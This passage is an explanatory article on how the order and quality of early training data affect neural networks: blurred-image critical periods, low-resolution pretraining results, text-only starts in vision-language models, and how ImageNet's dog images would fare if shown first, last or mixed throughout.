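Early training on upside-down pictures left no comparable damage, and early training on pure noise did less harm than blur. Achille and colleagues suggest that a network learns little about photographs from noise, but learns from blurred ones that fine detail does not exist. If they are right, starting with misleading data can do more harm than starting with meaningless data.

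Other networks recover well from a blurry start. In *FastDINOv2*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model without labels on reduced images for 150 passes, then on full-size ones for 50. They tested a classifier built on its features on 100 ImageNet categories. Standard training for 250 passes gave 78.6%.

| Size in the first stage | Share of pixels kept | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 128 × 128 | 33% | 77.7% |
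| 112 × 112 | 25% | 78.4% |
| 96 × 96 | 18% | 77.2% |
| 64 × 64 | 8% | 70.6% |

Accuracy already falls slightly in the third row from the top, but it drops sharply only in the last row, at 64 by 64. Achille and colleagues' blur kept 6% of the pixels, which is close to that last row. The two results may therefore agree that the harm lasts only when the early pictures lose nearly all their detail. This is an inference, because the experiments used different networks and Zhang and colleagues did not set out to test critical periods. Their model also had only 50 passes at full size, so the 64-pixel version may simply have needed more time.

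Early training without images can also have lasting effects. In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models on text alone for the first 25% to 75% of training, keeping the total number of image-text examples the same. These models were clearly worse at answering questions about images than models trained with images from the start.

*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* examined the internal activity of models with a similar training history. Each model went through a text-only stage of a different length, followed by the same amount of mixed training. The longer the text-only stage, the weaker the activity in the layers reserved for images, and the less attention the model gave to the image. The models apparently learned to answer based on what is usual in text. The runs differ in their total amount of text, so they isolate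 the effect of timing less well than Brown and colleagues' comparison does.

### A narrow subset shown first, last or throughout

None of these experiments took otherwise identical networks and changed when in training they saw one subject, such as dogs. Any claim about how that timing would affect ImageNet's dogs is therefore an inference.

If all the dogs came last, the final 12% of training would contain only dog labels. The network could lower its loss by raising the scores of the 120 breeds for every picture, so it would probably classify most images as a dog breed. The features would change more slowly than the last layer, but they could still shift towards dogs. A network retrained on fractals produced fractal flowers in Deep Dream, which is anecdotal evidence of such a shift.

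If the dogs came first, the network would probably lose much of its ability to name breeds, because none of the later labels would be dog breeds. Features such as fur and snouts could survive where they help with cats, foxes or bears. It is harder to predict whether a narrow start would also make the network worse at other subjects. Starting with simple shapes helped in Bengio and colleagues' experiment. But *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (Ash and Adams, 2019) found that networks trained first on a random half of a dataset and then on all of it did worse on new images than networks trained on all of it from the start. Shrinking the weights and adding a little noise before the second stage closed most of the gap, so an early disadvantage is not always permanent.

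Evidence from staged training suggests that mixing the dog images in throughout is the safest choice, and random batches already do this. Mixing prevents long gaps in which a network can forget, though larger models forget less. But dogs would still make up 12% of the training, so mixing cannot correct their over-representation.

Researchers could test the effect of order directly by training three copies of GoogLeNet on the same images, with the dogs first, last or mixed in, and with the same step sizes for dogs in each case. They could then compare the networks' accuracy on dogs and on everything else, and run Deep Dream on the same photographs with all three.
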